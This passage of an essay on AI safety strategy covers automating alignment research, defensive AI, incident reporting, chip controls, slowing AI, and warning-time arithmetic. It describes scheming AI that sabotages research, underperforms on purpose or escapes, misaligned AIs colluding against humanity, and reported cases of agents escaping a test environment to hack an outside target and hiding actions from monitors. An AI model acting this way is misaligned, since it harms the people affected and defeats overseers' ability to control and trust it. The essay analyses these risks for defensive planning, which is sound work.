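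*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, recorded at Anthropic in April 2025, uses a simple model of a single developer. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built, and its safety range is the level of capability it knows how to make safe. It has to keep the frontier below the top of that range all the way to superintelligence. AI can speed up both capabilities research and safety research. If it makes capabilities research ten times faster while safety researchers still work at human speed, the five years they would have had to prepare for the next dangerous system become six months. The developer can either use AI to speed up safety research too or hold back its work on capabilities.

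Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems do a great deal of useful safety work but can't yet cause a catastrophe, even by using what they discover. He argues that an AI able to escape human control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and would eventually need to do so to align the systems it built. So someone will probably have had an AI capable of this research for at least some time before a loss of control. This doesn't show how long that period would last, or that people could get the AI to do the work safely.

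Carlsmith treats AI that can do expert-level alignment research as a first goal. Building it should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which could do that research too. So if people can solve the whole problem themselves, they can also build a weaker AI to help them, and would probably finish sooner. Carlsmith also points out that nobody expects people to build superintelligence without AI's help, so it would be odd to insist that they align it without any.

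One difficulty is knowing whether the AI's research is any good. People can judge a lot of capabilities research by checking whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, in which people run experiments and see whether a theory predicts the results. But people can judge some alignment research, such as an argument that a new kind of system will be safe, only by thinking about it, and they have a poor record of agreeing on such questions. Carlsmith would first use AI for the experimental work, then use the results to find better ways to check the rest.

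He expects this problem to be smaller in many other areas of defensive work, including cybersecurity and forecasting. Events show whether a forecast was right, while a mistaken argument about a future superintelligence might look convincing until it was too late. So parts of civilian defense may be easier to leave to AI than alignment is.

A more serious difficulty is that the AI might secretly work against the people who use it, which researchers call scheming. It might sabotage its research, deliberately underperform, or try to escape from the company's computers. Carlsmith thinks it quite unlikely that the models available when he wrote the essay were scheming, and plausible that the first ones capable of expert alignment research wouldn't be either. If they were, people would have to check their work for sabotage, find ways to get their full effort, and block every other route to serious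 harm. He finds this scary, and his first response would be to look for another plan, such as slowing development. He would use schemers only long enough to learn how to build AI that doesn't scheme.

Even trustworthy AI researchers could run out of time. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to do all the alignment research in a rush during a fast takeoff, however much AI labor was available. In a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he adds that political agreements are probably harder to speed up than technical research, because they depend on people's interests and decisions. He also thinks biological defenses may not keep up as AI gives more people dangerous abilities.

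Carlsmith also sees a risk in starting too early, because people might spend precious time making today's AI do safety work that the next model would do far more efficiently. But he worries too that the promise of AI help will make people complacent, or give companies an excuse to build dangerous systems. He wants detailed plans for how people would pass the work to AI responsibly, and he expects them to have a lot to do before that handoff.

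### Work that can wait

The broad argument for punting fails because an aligned superintelligence may come too late for some dangers and can't restore every lost opportunity. But people can still leave a task to later AI if it consists mostly of thinking, they can check the result, and they expect to have an AI they trust with it before they need the answer.

The proofs of software security that IFP would postpone are good candidates for waiting, because a computer can check a finished proof. Waiting still carries some risk, since attackers may use AI to find flaws before defenders have fixed them. Designing a vaccine for an unknown virus could also mostly wait, but someone would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine, and governments can do more now to speed up those steps. Treaties are poor candidates, especially those that countries would sign only while they don't know who will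 win.

Waiting is a safe response to the risk of AI takeover only if people get trustworthy AI help before anyone builds a system able to take control. They can't rely on AI to arrange this, because they wouldn't yet have AI they could trust. Someone has to choose which systems to trust with the work and leave enough time to check what they produce.

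## The case for preparing the means to respond

Even if later AI designs a vaccine or a software fix, a government still has to pay for the work, test the result and get thousands of hospitals or water companies to use it. Advocates of preparing to respond want to act now so that those steps take less time. For example, a health ministry would sign a contract with a mask factory, pay it to rehearse switching its production lines, and decide in advance what evidence would lead the ministry to place an order.

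### Using the adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer exists because an AI ability that is expensive to develop at first soon becomes cheap, even while the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising. Chips get cheaper, researchers find training methods that need less computing, and later developers learn from the first one. Suppose the first model that can guide a novice through making a known virus costs $500 million to train, and the cost of training a model with that ability halves every six months. The cost would fall to about $30 million after two years and $2 million after four. By then hundreds of organizations could afford to train such a model, and one of them might publish it.

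Toner therefore thinks governments can't keep the ability away from terrorists indefinitely. She imagines a world in which building a small nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the few places that had enough. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would instead use the buffer to teach the companies that run critical infrastructure about the attacks they will face, to build the newest models' skills into ordinary security software, and to plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. In biology, her suggestions include production capacity that can quickly scale up whichever vaccine people need, and stockpiles of protective gear. She calls this a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field. Some items are finished defenses and others only speed up a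 later response, so her proposal falls between building now and preparing to respond.

To lengthen the buffer, defenders can start it earlier with better forecasts, for example from trials that measure how much a model helps novices with the steps of making a weapon. They can also end it later by delaying the release of open models. Toner values the present lag of months or years before openly available models match private ones, and she would support limited efforts to extend it. Better forecasts help only people who act on them, but a later release gives everyone more time, including organizations that don't follow forecasts, as might be true of a water company.

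Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. She writes that she wouldn't "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and the possibility of losing control of AI.

### Deciding what can wait

The software proofs that IFP would postpone illustrate how to divide the work between now and later. In formal verification, an engineer writes down exactly what a program must do, for instance that a dam's gates never open unless two sensors agree that the water is high. The engineer then proves mathematically, with a computer's help, that the code obeys this rule for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some. But the proof doesn't establish that the rule is adequate, and this one wouldn't protect anyone if both sensors were faulty.

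IFP thinks the price of such proofs could fall suddenly as models get better at analyzing large codebases. So besides reforming procurement, it wants the government to measure AI's progress on this work so that it knows when to act. If the price collapses and an agency needs two years to sign a contract, the dam will run its old software for at least two more years.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving, argued more generally in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that people should do now whatever AI will be comparatively worst at when the danger comes. She expects AI to learn fastest where success shows quickly. Developers can train a model to write good plans for stopping an epidemic, because people can read and rate the plans, but training one to manage the thousands of people who would carry out a plan is much harder. She would therefore start early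 on physical infrastructure. She would also start early on spreading ideas, because leaders may consider a treaty to slow AI and spend computing power on defense only if people have already been discussing one for years.

Biology is harder to divide this way, because preparing to respond involves a good deal of building now. IFP suggests that signs of dangerous biological ability in early versions of a model could trigger a build-up of protective equipment and sewage monitoring for new pathogens. That works only if factories can deliver the equipment before the ability spreads. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, compare this with Mythos, the model that Anthropic gave selected organizations through Project Glasswing. Those defenders may have needed only a few weeks of private access to patch their code. Vaccines and stockpiles take much longer, so Leicht and Phillips-Robins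 want governments to begin before the dangerous models exist.

### Bringing useful AI forward

If the response will depend on AI, people can also try to get the right kinds of AI sooner. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends three groups of applications. The first would help people understand what is happening, such as forecasting systems with a record of accuracy. The second would help people cooperate, for instance by searching for a deal that several governments could accept, or by checking that governments are keeping to a treaty without exposing their secrets. The third would address particular dangers. For example, a monitoring system could detect a new virus early enough to contain it.

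To prepare the tool that looks for deals, for example, researchers could collect records of past negotiations and write a test that scores the quality of an agreement, since developers make faster progress on things they can measure. They could build scaffolding, which is software around an existing model that helps it with a particular kind of task. They could persuade AI companies to set aside computing power for negotiation. They could also get foreign ministries used to the tool, so that diplomats don't have to decide whether to trust it during a crisis.

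Forethought thinks this may bring an application forward by only weeks where companies already compete, and by many months or even years where they have little reason to invest. It doesn't expect gains of decades. But when AI is advancing quickly, a few months' difference could determine whether a virus detector is ready before a model that helps people design viruses.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, describe ways the effort could be wasted. Companies might have built the same tool anyway, or might stop investing in it once a charity does. New models could make the work irrelevant, as deep learning did to older translation software. So they would choose applications with little commercial appeal, aim for gains in the near future, and prefer good datasets to software written for a single model. They also acknowledge that some applications,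 especially automated research, could speed up AI in general, which they would count as a downside. They think a negotiation tool would speed it up very little.

Work on these tools can begin without the wide agreement that a restriction needs. Choosing which tools to build is harder. Forethought warns that software for cooperation could help a small group take and keep power. For example, an AI that helps governments negotiate agreements could also help two generals agree on terms for a coup.

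### Reserving AI labor for defense

Good tools won't help much with safety if their owners use them for something else. Once AI does most AI research, a developer might have the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers. Cotra worries that it would put only 100 of them on safety. That might be more than the company had before, but the other 99,900 would be making AI more powerful. She thinks this is the most likely way for developers' safety plans to fail. The leading companies all say they will use AI to help make later AI safe, but when she spoke in 2025, they had not said how much of their AI they would use for this.

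Cotra wants developers to redirect as much AI labor as possible to alignment, software repair, biological defense and better decision-making. She thinks of this as a less absolute version of a pause. Developers could put any share of AI labor into improving AI, from almost all of it in a race to none in a complete halt. She would also like to slow the whole transition, so that a change that might have taken one year takes ten or twenty.

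Such a promise would be hard to enforce. An agreement among companies to spend half their computing power on safety might break antitrust law. A legal requirement would need inspectors with enough technical knowledge to judge what counts as safety research, and Cotra doesn't think regulators have them. OpenAI once pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, but that amount becomes a smaller part of the company's total each time it buys more chips. Cotra would prefer companies to raise the share steadily as their models improve, because large organizations rarely manage to change direction suddenly.

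Charities and governments could also pay for defensive AI labor, if someone would sell it to them. A developer with a large lead might keep its best model to itself, or find its chips too valuable to rent out. Cotra suggests that a funder could own chips, rent them to businesses in normal times and take them back in a crisis. The funder would still need a deal with a developer to run the latest models on them, and it would have to make decisions faster. At Cotra's organization, a grant proposal usually started with a junior employee and passed through two to four layers of approval, a process she thought unsuitable for spending a billion dollars on one kind of work.

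The plan probably needs Carlsmith's sweet spot, the period when AI is useful but can't yet cause a catastrophe, to last six months or more. It also needs AI that is good at the right things. Companies train their models hardest on coding and AI research, so they might end up with a system that is very good at improving AI but mediocre at biology or diplomacy. People also have to be able to trust the AI's work. Cotra points out that a misaligned AI might want to keep the option of threatening people with a biological weapon, which would give it a reason to do a bad job on vaccines as well as on alignment.

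### What governments need beforehand

The American government's reaction to Mythos is an example of responding without preparation. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe how, after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, companies with early access warned that it could endanger critical infrastructure. In early June, the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins doubt that a process with unknown standards and disputed legal authority can reliably make anyone safer.

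A law could settle some of this in advance. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that any event count as an incident if it weakens a claim in the "national security case", the set of claims about why an AI system is safe enough. If a developer has claimed that its model can't escape a test environment, a near-escape would be an incident even if it did no harm. The developer would have to notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, get access to the system to find the cause, and require stronger security.

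By late 2026, governments had built parts of a system for reporting AI incidents but had done much less to prepare a response. California, New York and the European Union had passed laws requiring developers to report incidents. But according to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, no American federal plan covered what should happen when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China put AI security incidents in its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Listing these incidents in the plan doesn't settle how officials would respond to one.

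On October 4, 2026, President Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with recommendations due in 120 days, in about February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that its chair, Jay Clayton, wants a process for companies to report incidents and for industry and government to coordinate their responses. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the task force may examine whether to require reporting, and that some Democrats doubt it will produce enforceable protections. In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to stop foreign states and criminals from misusing American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Creating the two task forces was only a first step, though both might produce a response plan.

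Officials also need experience with AI before they have to rely on it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) found that private employers' job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that might handle an epidemic or a power failure had much less practice. She worries that an agency that avoids AI for years will rush to adopt it during a crisis, with little testing and heavy dependence on the vendor. She recommends faster procurement, better pay for technical staff, and emergency teams of outside experts who could join the government at short notice. Those experts would still need security clearances and permission to install their tools, so agencies would have to arrange much of this beforehand.

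The gap had narrowed somewhat by 2026. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal use of AI had accelerated but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies. Leicht and Phillips-Robins wrote in July that the government's deepest knowledge of AI was at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, and that most other agencies sorely lacked such expertise. They thought neither the government nor outside organizations could yet do large-scale testing of models before release.

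Exercises let people find gaps before an emergency. RAND's "Day After AGI" series puts participants in a simulated meeting of senior national security officials, who have to recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, recommends contingency plans, a review after each incident, and regular exercises that include AI companies. Some responses would need other countries to take part. Chatham House suggests extending existing arrangements, such as those of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, because this wouldn't require a new treaty. Someone would still have to decide when an AI incident had become an international emergency, a question a humanitarian relief worker raises in *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*.

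### When the alarm is late or nobody acts

All these preparations depend on someone noticing the danger in time. Cotra doubts that standard tests will provide a clear alarm, because models keep reaching top scores and researchers then write harder tests. A perfect score on the tests available in 2025 wouldn't have convinced her that a model could take over the world. She thinks an AI company making discoveries much faster than before would be a very clear sign, but it would come very late and the company might keep it secret. She would like developers to publish their best internal test scores every three months, even when they have no new product to release.

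Incident reporting can also start late, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed what CNAS calls the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and hacking an outside target, the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. OpenAI didn't discover until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. A 24-hour reporting deadline starting from that discovery would have expired eight days after the attack ended.

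Even after a clear warning, people may hesitate. Cotra agreed with her interviewer that a donor might put off spending billions of dollars for fear that the signs of an AI takeoff would prove to be a false alarm. A finance minister would have the same fear. Cotra also thinks a few officials with secret data would struggle to persuade a whole country. She would rather the evidence be public, so that a known skeptic such as Arvind Narayanan could examine it and perhaps change his mind.

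An excessive response to one alarm can also discourage people from raising the next one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that after the events of June, an executive who found dangerous biological abilities in a new model might hesitate to tell the government. Officials could reduce this risk by agreeing on several levels of response. Weak evidence might lead to more tests and a call to the mask factory, and only strong evidence would delay a release. CNAS wants the government to write a plan for compulsory testing now, in case voluntary cooperation fails. A president could still ignore the plan, but officials wouldn't have to write one while deciding whether to use it.

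Triggers are least reliable against takeover, because a model that deliberately did badly on tests might never set one off. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work deals with what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. His framework includes containing the system, neutralizing the threat, and strengthening infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such plans could help against systems like OpenAI's agents in July, which the company moved to contain once it knew what they had done. They would help much less against a system that could anticipate the plans and act before anyone used them.

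## The case for restricting or slowing AI instead

Some people think that neither defenses built today nor AI help during a takeoff will be enough. They would stop developers from building the most dangerous systems, or at least keep those systems away from terrorists and criminals. They distrust defenses against an AI takeover because the attacker may be more capable than everyone who planned the defense, and defenses against misuse because a single attack that gets through could kill millions of people.

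### Who would supply the defenses

Buterin expects that if the leading AI turned on humanity, the second-strongest could protect people with air filters, sensors and secure software. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that in *AI 2027* the best AIs all belong to one coalition, so they would also design the filters and write the software. If one of these defenses could stop a takeover, the AIs could fail to develop it or supply a version that worked badly.

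Having more AI companies might not solve this. The same commenter expected even hundreds of companies to train their models with similar methods and data, which could give the models similar flaws. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, thought that if there were several superintelligences and all were misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. One of them might instead side with people in return for a bigger share than the other AIs would offer, but people would have no way to enforce the bargain once it had won.

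Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought people might catch an AI that was holding back. A developer could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts to write their own list. If the experts think of an excellent project that the AI left out, the developer has some evidence of sabotage and can train the AI to stop. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could present impressive projects and neglect only the few that would hinder it. He compared this to the situation with AI companies today. Outside experts could list the reforms that would best keep a company's leaders from gaining too much power, but even if the company were carrying out none of the top ten, people wouldn't agree that this proved bad intentions.

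Finnveden answered that a developer's whole staff would have far more influence over their AI than a few nonprofits have over a company. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who didn't. Davidson himself doubted that a real company would make that much effort.

Davidson's check should work best for defenses that people already understand. An engineer can measure how many germs a lamp kills, whoever designed it. It would be much harder to notice that an AI had withheld an idea no human expert would have had. That favors simple defenses and defenses that people have tested before they need a superintelligence's help.

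Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far a trustworthy AI could lag behind the leading AI and still protect people. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too much. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Davidson thought a six-month gap would be fine, because taking over and building physical defenses would both take years.

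### Routes that nobody guarded

Even an honest supplier of defenses would have to know which attacks to defend against. *AI 2027* describes an attack with biological weapons, and Buterin's reply explains how people might survive it. But a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than its opponents could think of, as the commenter who raised the coalition problem also argued.

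*If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* makes the same argument at more length. It appears on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose the United States required its DNA laboratories to refuse orders for dangerous sequences. An AI could pay a laboratory in another country to fill the order, or disguise the sequence to get past the screening software. If every laboratory in the world were secure, the AI could buy robots and have them build a secret one, or start a religion and ask its followers for help. An AI able to rewrite the whole internet so that a superintelligence found no gaps would almost surely be dangerous too. The page concludes that the only realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before someone creates it.

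This conclusion assumes that a superintelligence can always find another way, which nobody can test. It also leaves out weaker systems. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) describes an AI that is excellent at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. If it expects its developer to replace it in a few months, it may attack immediately, even with poor odds. Secure power grids and careful DNA laboratories could defeat such an attacker. Seth Herd, in a comment on the post, thinks defenses like these might make people safer for months or years, until AI can plan at a superhuman level.

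Defenders also have to obey laws that an attacker can ignore. A security company's AI can protect a client's computers, but it can't legally break into a stranger's computer to delete a copy of the attacking AI. A police AI could act only after a crime, and only in its own country. A military AI could act abroad, but it might start a war. The police might never have a reason to stop an AI that gained power just by persuading people. The owner of a dangerous AI may refuse to shut it down, perhaps because he thinks it's harmless or wants it to take over.

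The law helps defenders as well. They can raise money openly, hire staff and ask the authorities for help, and the public is more likely to trust them. Governments could also give defensive AI more legal powers, though that would raise concerns about how governments used those powers. So otto.barten and Martin call the balance uncertain, and they recommend several layers of defense, so that one layer may stop what another misses. But they warn that the layers won't help if success in one area is enough for a takeover. For example, an AI that gained control of a single weapon of mass destruction might be able to threaten people into obeying it, even if their hospitals were secure.

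Yudkowsky objects that people may fail to build defenses even when they have the technology. In July 2025, he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions they had developed with the help of chatbots. If defensive AI naturally stayed ahead of harmful AI, he would have expected such an AI to exist before it was needed. He also noted that COVID hadn't led governments to shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defenses.

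He overstates this somewhat, since people do sometimes build good defenses after a disaster, as they did with Operation Warp Speed and the long effort to secure the internet. But building defenses afterward would be little help if the first disaster is a successful takeover.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers when people can choose. But nobody has made murder impossible, so societies rely on catching murderers. For superintelligence, he thinks people must make sure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are trustworthy, though some weaker ones may not need to be. He wants governments to coordinate internationally on how companies develop advanced AI, and thinks this could work even if attackers generally have the advantage.

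### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

The fullest plan for nonproliferation is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas or code, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

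Suppose a company in Singapore buys 10,000 chips and intends to smuggle them to a buyer it isn't allowed to supply. Under the plan, the seller would need a license that lists the chips and says who will receive them. Inspectors would visit the data center, and cameras that reveal tampering would show whether the chips were still there. The chips could also estimate their location by timing signals from several known points. The estimate would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, but that is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in. A chip would switch itself off if it detected that it was in the wrong country or if its permission to run wasn't regularly renewed. Hendrycks and colleagues think manufacturers could add these features by updating the software built into existing chips.

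Controlling chips won't stop a terrorist from using a model that someone else has trained. So they also want developers to protect their model weights from hackers and disloyal employees, and to build models that detect and refuse dangerous requests. They propose several layers of protection because they expect each one to fail sometimes.

Toner's objection follows from her point that any given AI ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage, soon gets cheap even while the best models get more expensive. Export controls could limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, and so who trains the world's best model. But they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, which may eventually be all terrorists need.

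Chip restrictions are therefore better suited to preventing takeover than to preventing misuse, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues designed theirs for. Toner is pessimistic about using location-tracking chips against terrorists, but thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement about advanced AI. She also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because takeover sounds strange. When she presses them, they often turn out to be at least as worried about takeover, and to want a delay of a year or two rather than permanent controls. She thinks they would be more convincing if they said so.

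Kapoor and Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the controls would erode even faster. They say that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, and that other countries can catch up in about the same time. To keep a dangerous ability from the public for longer, a government would have to ban some open-weight models and restrict access to the rest through licenses. It might then have to approve each new model, or stop AI researchers from moving abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of the controls to say in advance which of these steps they would refuse to take.

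They also worry that the powers would outlast the threat they were meant to address. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it to hide their messages. It also proposed that encryption products include a way for officials to read private messages, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, so a ban that worked would have harmed ordinary users more than criminals.

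The comparison fits cybersecurity better than biology. A criminal and a hospital can both use AI to find flaws in the hospital's software, so a ban on such AI would deprive both of a useful tool. Few people need instructions for making smallpox, so a developer can train a model to refuse to give them and still let doctors use it for nearly everything else. This works only until someone releases an open model without the restriction.

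Kapoor and Narayanan's last objection is that nonproliferation can fail suddenly. If a new training method made dangerous models cheap, all the attackers the controls had held back could get one at about the same time. A country that had relied on the controls might have done little to protect its hospitals and power grids. But they don't oppose every restriction. They call export controls on chips a modest step, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. Toner accepts short delays too. So the dispute is over whether governments should try to keep dangerous abilities away from the public indefinitely.

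### Slowing AI to gain time

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Five days later it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). The signers feared that AI would speed up its own development while competition kept companies racing. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for the means to slow down later and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

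In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that he used to think companies could manage the risks by investing in safety, but now believes they must also improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks nobody asked for. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could take lasting control of large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to work on alignment.

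He proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise hinder them. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He didn't propose a halt, and he wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it couldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added principles for legislation.

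Amodei mainly wants time to make AI itself safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a reason closer to the case for building defenses. He said companies might have to slow down to leave "enough time for society to harden" against new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If a water company needs three years to replace its control software and attackers will have a dangerous model in two, a one-year delay could prevent a disaster. But the company still has to replace the software, and if it waits until the extra year to start, it will be just as exposed when the delay ends.

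The protection a slowdown offers also depends on whether it slows research or only public release. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would help the water company, because criminals can't use a model that no one has released or stolen, but it would not delay a system that attempted a takeover from inside the company that built it.

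AI companies and countries are unlikely to slow down for long, because each risks falling behind if it acts alone. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that voluntary pauses couldn't end the AI race and predicted that governments would restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If China thought an American project was about to produce a superintelligence, it could bribe an employee to spoil the training data, attack the data center's cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. If each country expected the other to respond this way, neither would have much reason to start such a project. The standoff might postpone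 superintelligence without a treaty, and it would also address the danger that one side lost control of its AI.

The plan would also depend on data centers staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. The plan could still go badly wrong if one government mistook an ordinary data center for a dangerous project, or answered sabotage with a worse attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections and agreed rules about escalation to make this less likely. Arranging these would take some of the same diplomacy as a treaty.

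### What restraint takes from defenders

A company that can't use the best AI to find flaws in its own software may have to wait for access until attackers have it too. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to avoid this by releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing is one example. But a small hospital is unlikely to be a partner, so it depends on its software suppliers having early access.

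Selected defenders can lose access as well. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program is for security researchers who have verified their identities. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* relays a TechCrunch report that five of them found their access revoked. OpenAI blamed a technical error and asked them to verify their identities again. The number is small, and the error had no apparent connection with OpenAI's decision to pause training around the same time. But a researcher locked out while trying to stop an attack would lose time whatever the cause.

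Pauses can interrupt defensive work inside AI companies too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach its critical level of hacking ability as reasons for tighter controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using its frontier models for research tasks that could run code or reach the internet, then let tasks resume one at a time. In mid-August, much of the work with Astra was still on hold until engineers could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI said the stricter standards had caused significant costs and delays.

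OpenAI also said it expected AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If that happens, a pause will take many of those models out of use just when something has gone wrong. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving its safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. Other developers could set up such systems before they need them, so that the research meant to end a pause can continue during it.

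In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which they used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1.

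Some defensive work continued during the pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that the company fixed before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released a corrected version. So a developer can stop most uses of a powerful model and still use it to look for weaknesses under close supervision.

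It is harder to know whether the pause lasted long enough. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but the evaluators hadn't checked this.

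Some restrictions remain. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI says it trains frontier models without live internet access and is still holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither measure takes away a model that defenders already have, but if GPT-6.1 Astra is better at finding flaws, they will have to wait for that help.

An 11-day pause inside one company is weak evidence that restraint harms defenders elsewhere. A longer pause that covered released models could do much more damage to any plan that relies on AI to speed up the response, because the emergency that makes people need AI's help could also lead its developer to switch it off. A health ministry that plans to use AI in an epidemic could ask for a contract that guarantees access during a pause, or keep an open-weight model on its own computers. No developer could take that model away during an outbreak,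 though it would probably be weaker than the best one and attackers could download it too.

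## How much time defenders will have, and how much they need

Starting late works only if the warning leaves enough time for all the work, including the work that AI can't speed up. A health ministry with guaranteed access to AI can still fail if its masks arrive after people are infected.

Take a water company that learns attackers will soon have a model able to take over its pumps. Without AI, replacing its control software would take 24 months. For 18 of those, engineers would be finding flaws, rewriting code and planning tests, and AI could do much of this. For the other six, they would be waiting for new controllers to arrive and for the few nights when they can safely shut the pumps down. Let a be the months AI can't shorten, b the months it can, s the number of times faster AI makes that second part, and W the warning time in months. A response that begins at the warning succeeds only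 if

a + b/s ≤ W

With a = 6, b = 18 and s = 10, the company needs 6 + 1.8 = 7.8 months. The whole job goes only about three times as fast, even though AI does most of the work ten times as fast. A hundredfold speed-up would reduce the total to about 6.2 months, and no speed-up could reduce it below six.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, cites an AI weather model reported to run 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations. At that rate, the company's 18 months of desk work would take less than 20 minutes, but the controllers would still arrive half a year later.

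The speed-up a defender needs rises steeply as the warning gets shorter. AI has to make the water company's desk work three times faster if the company has 12 months, and 18 times faster if it has seven. With less than six months, the company can't finish at all.

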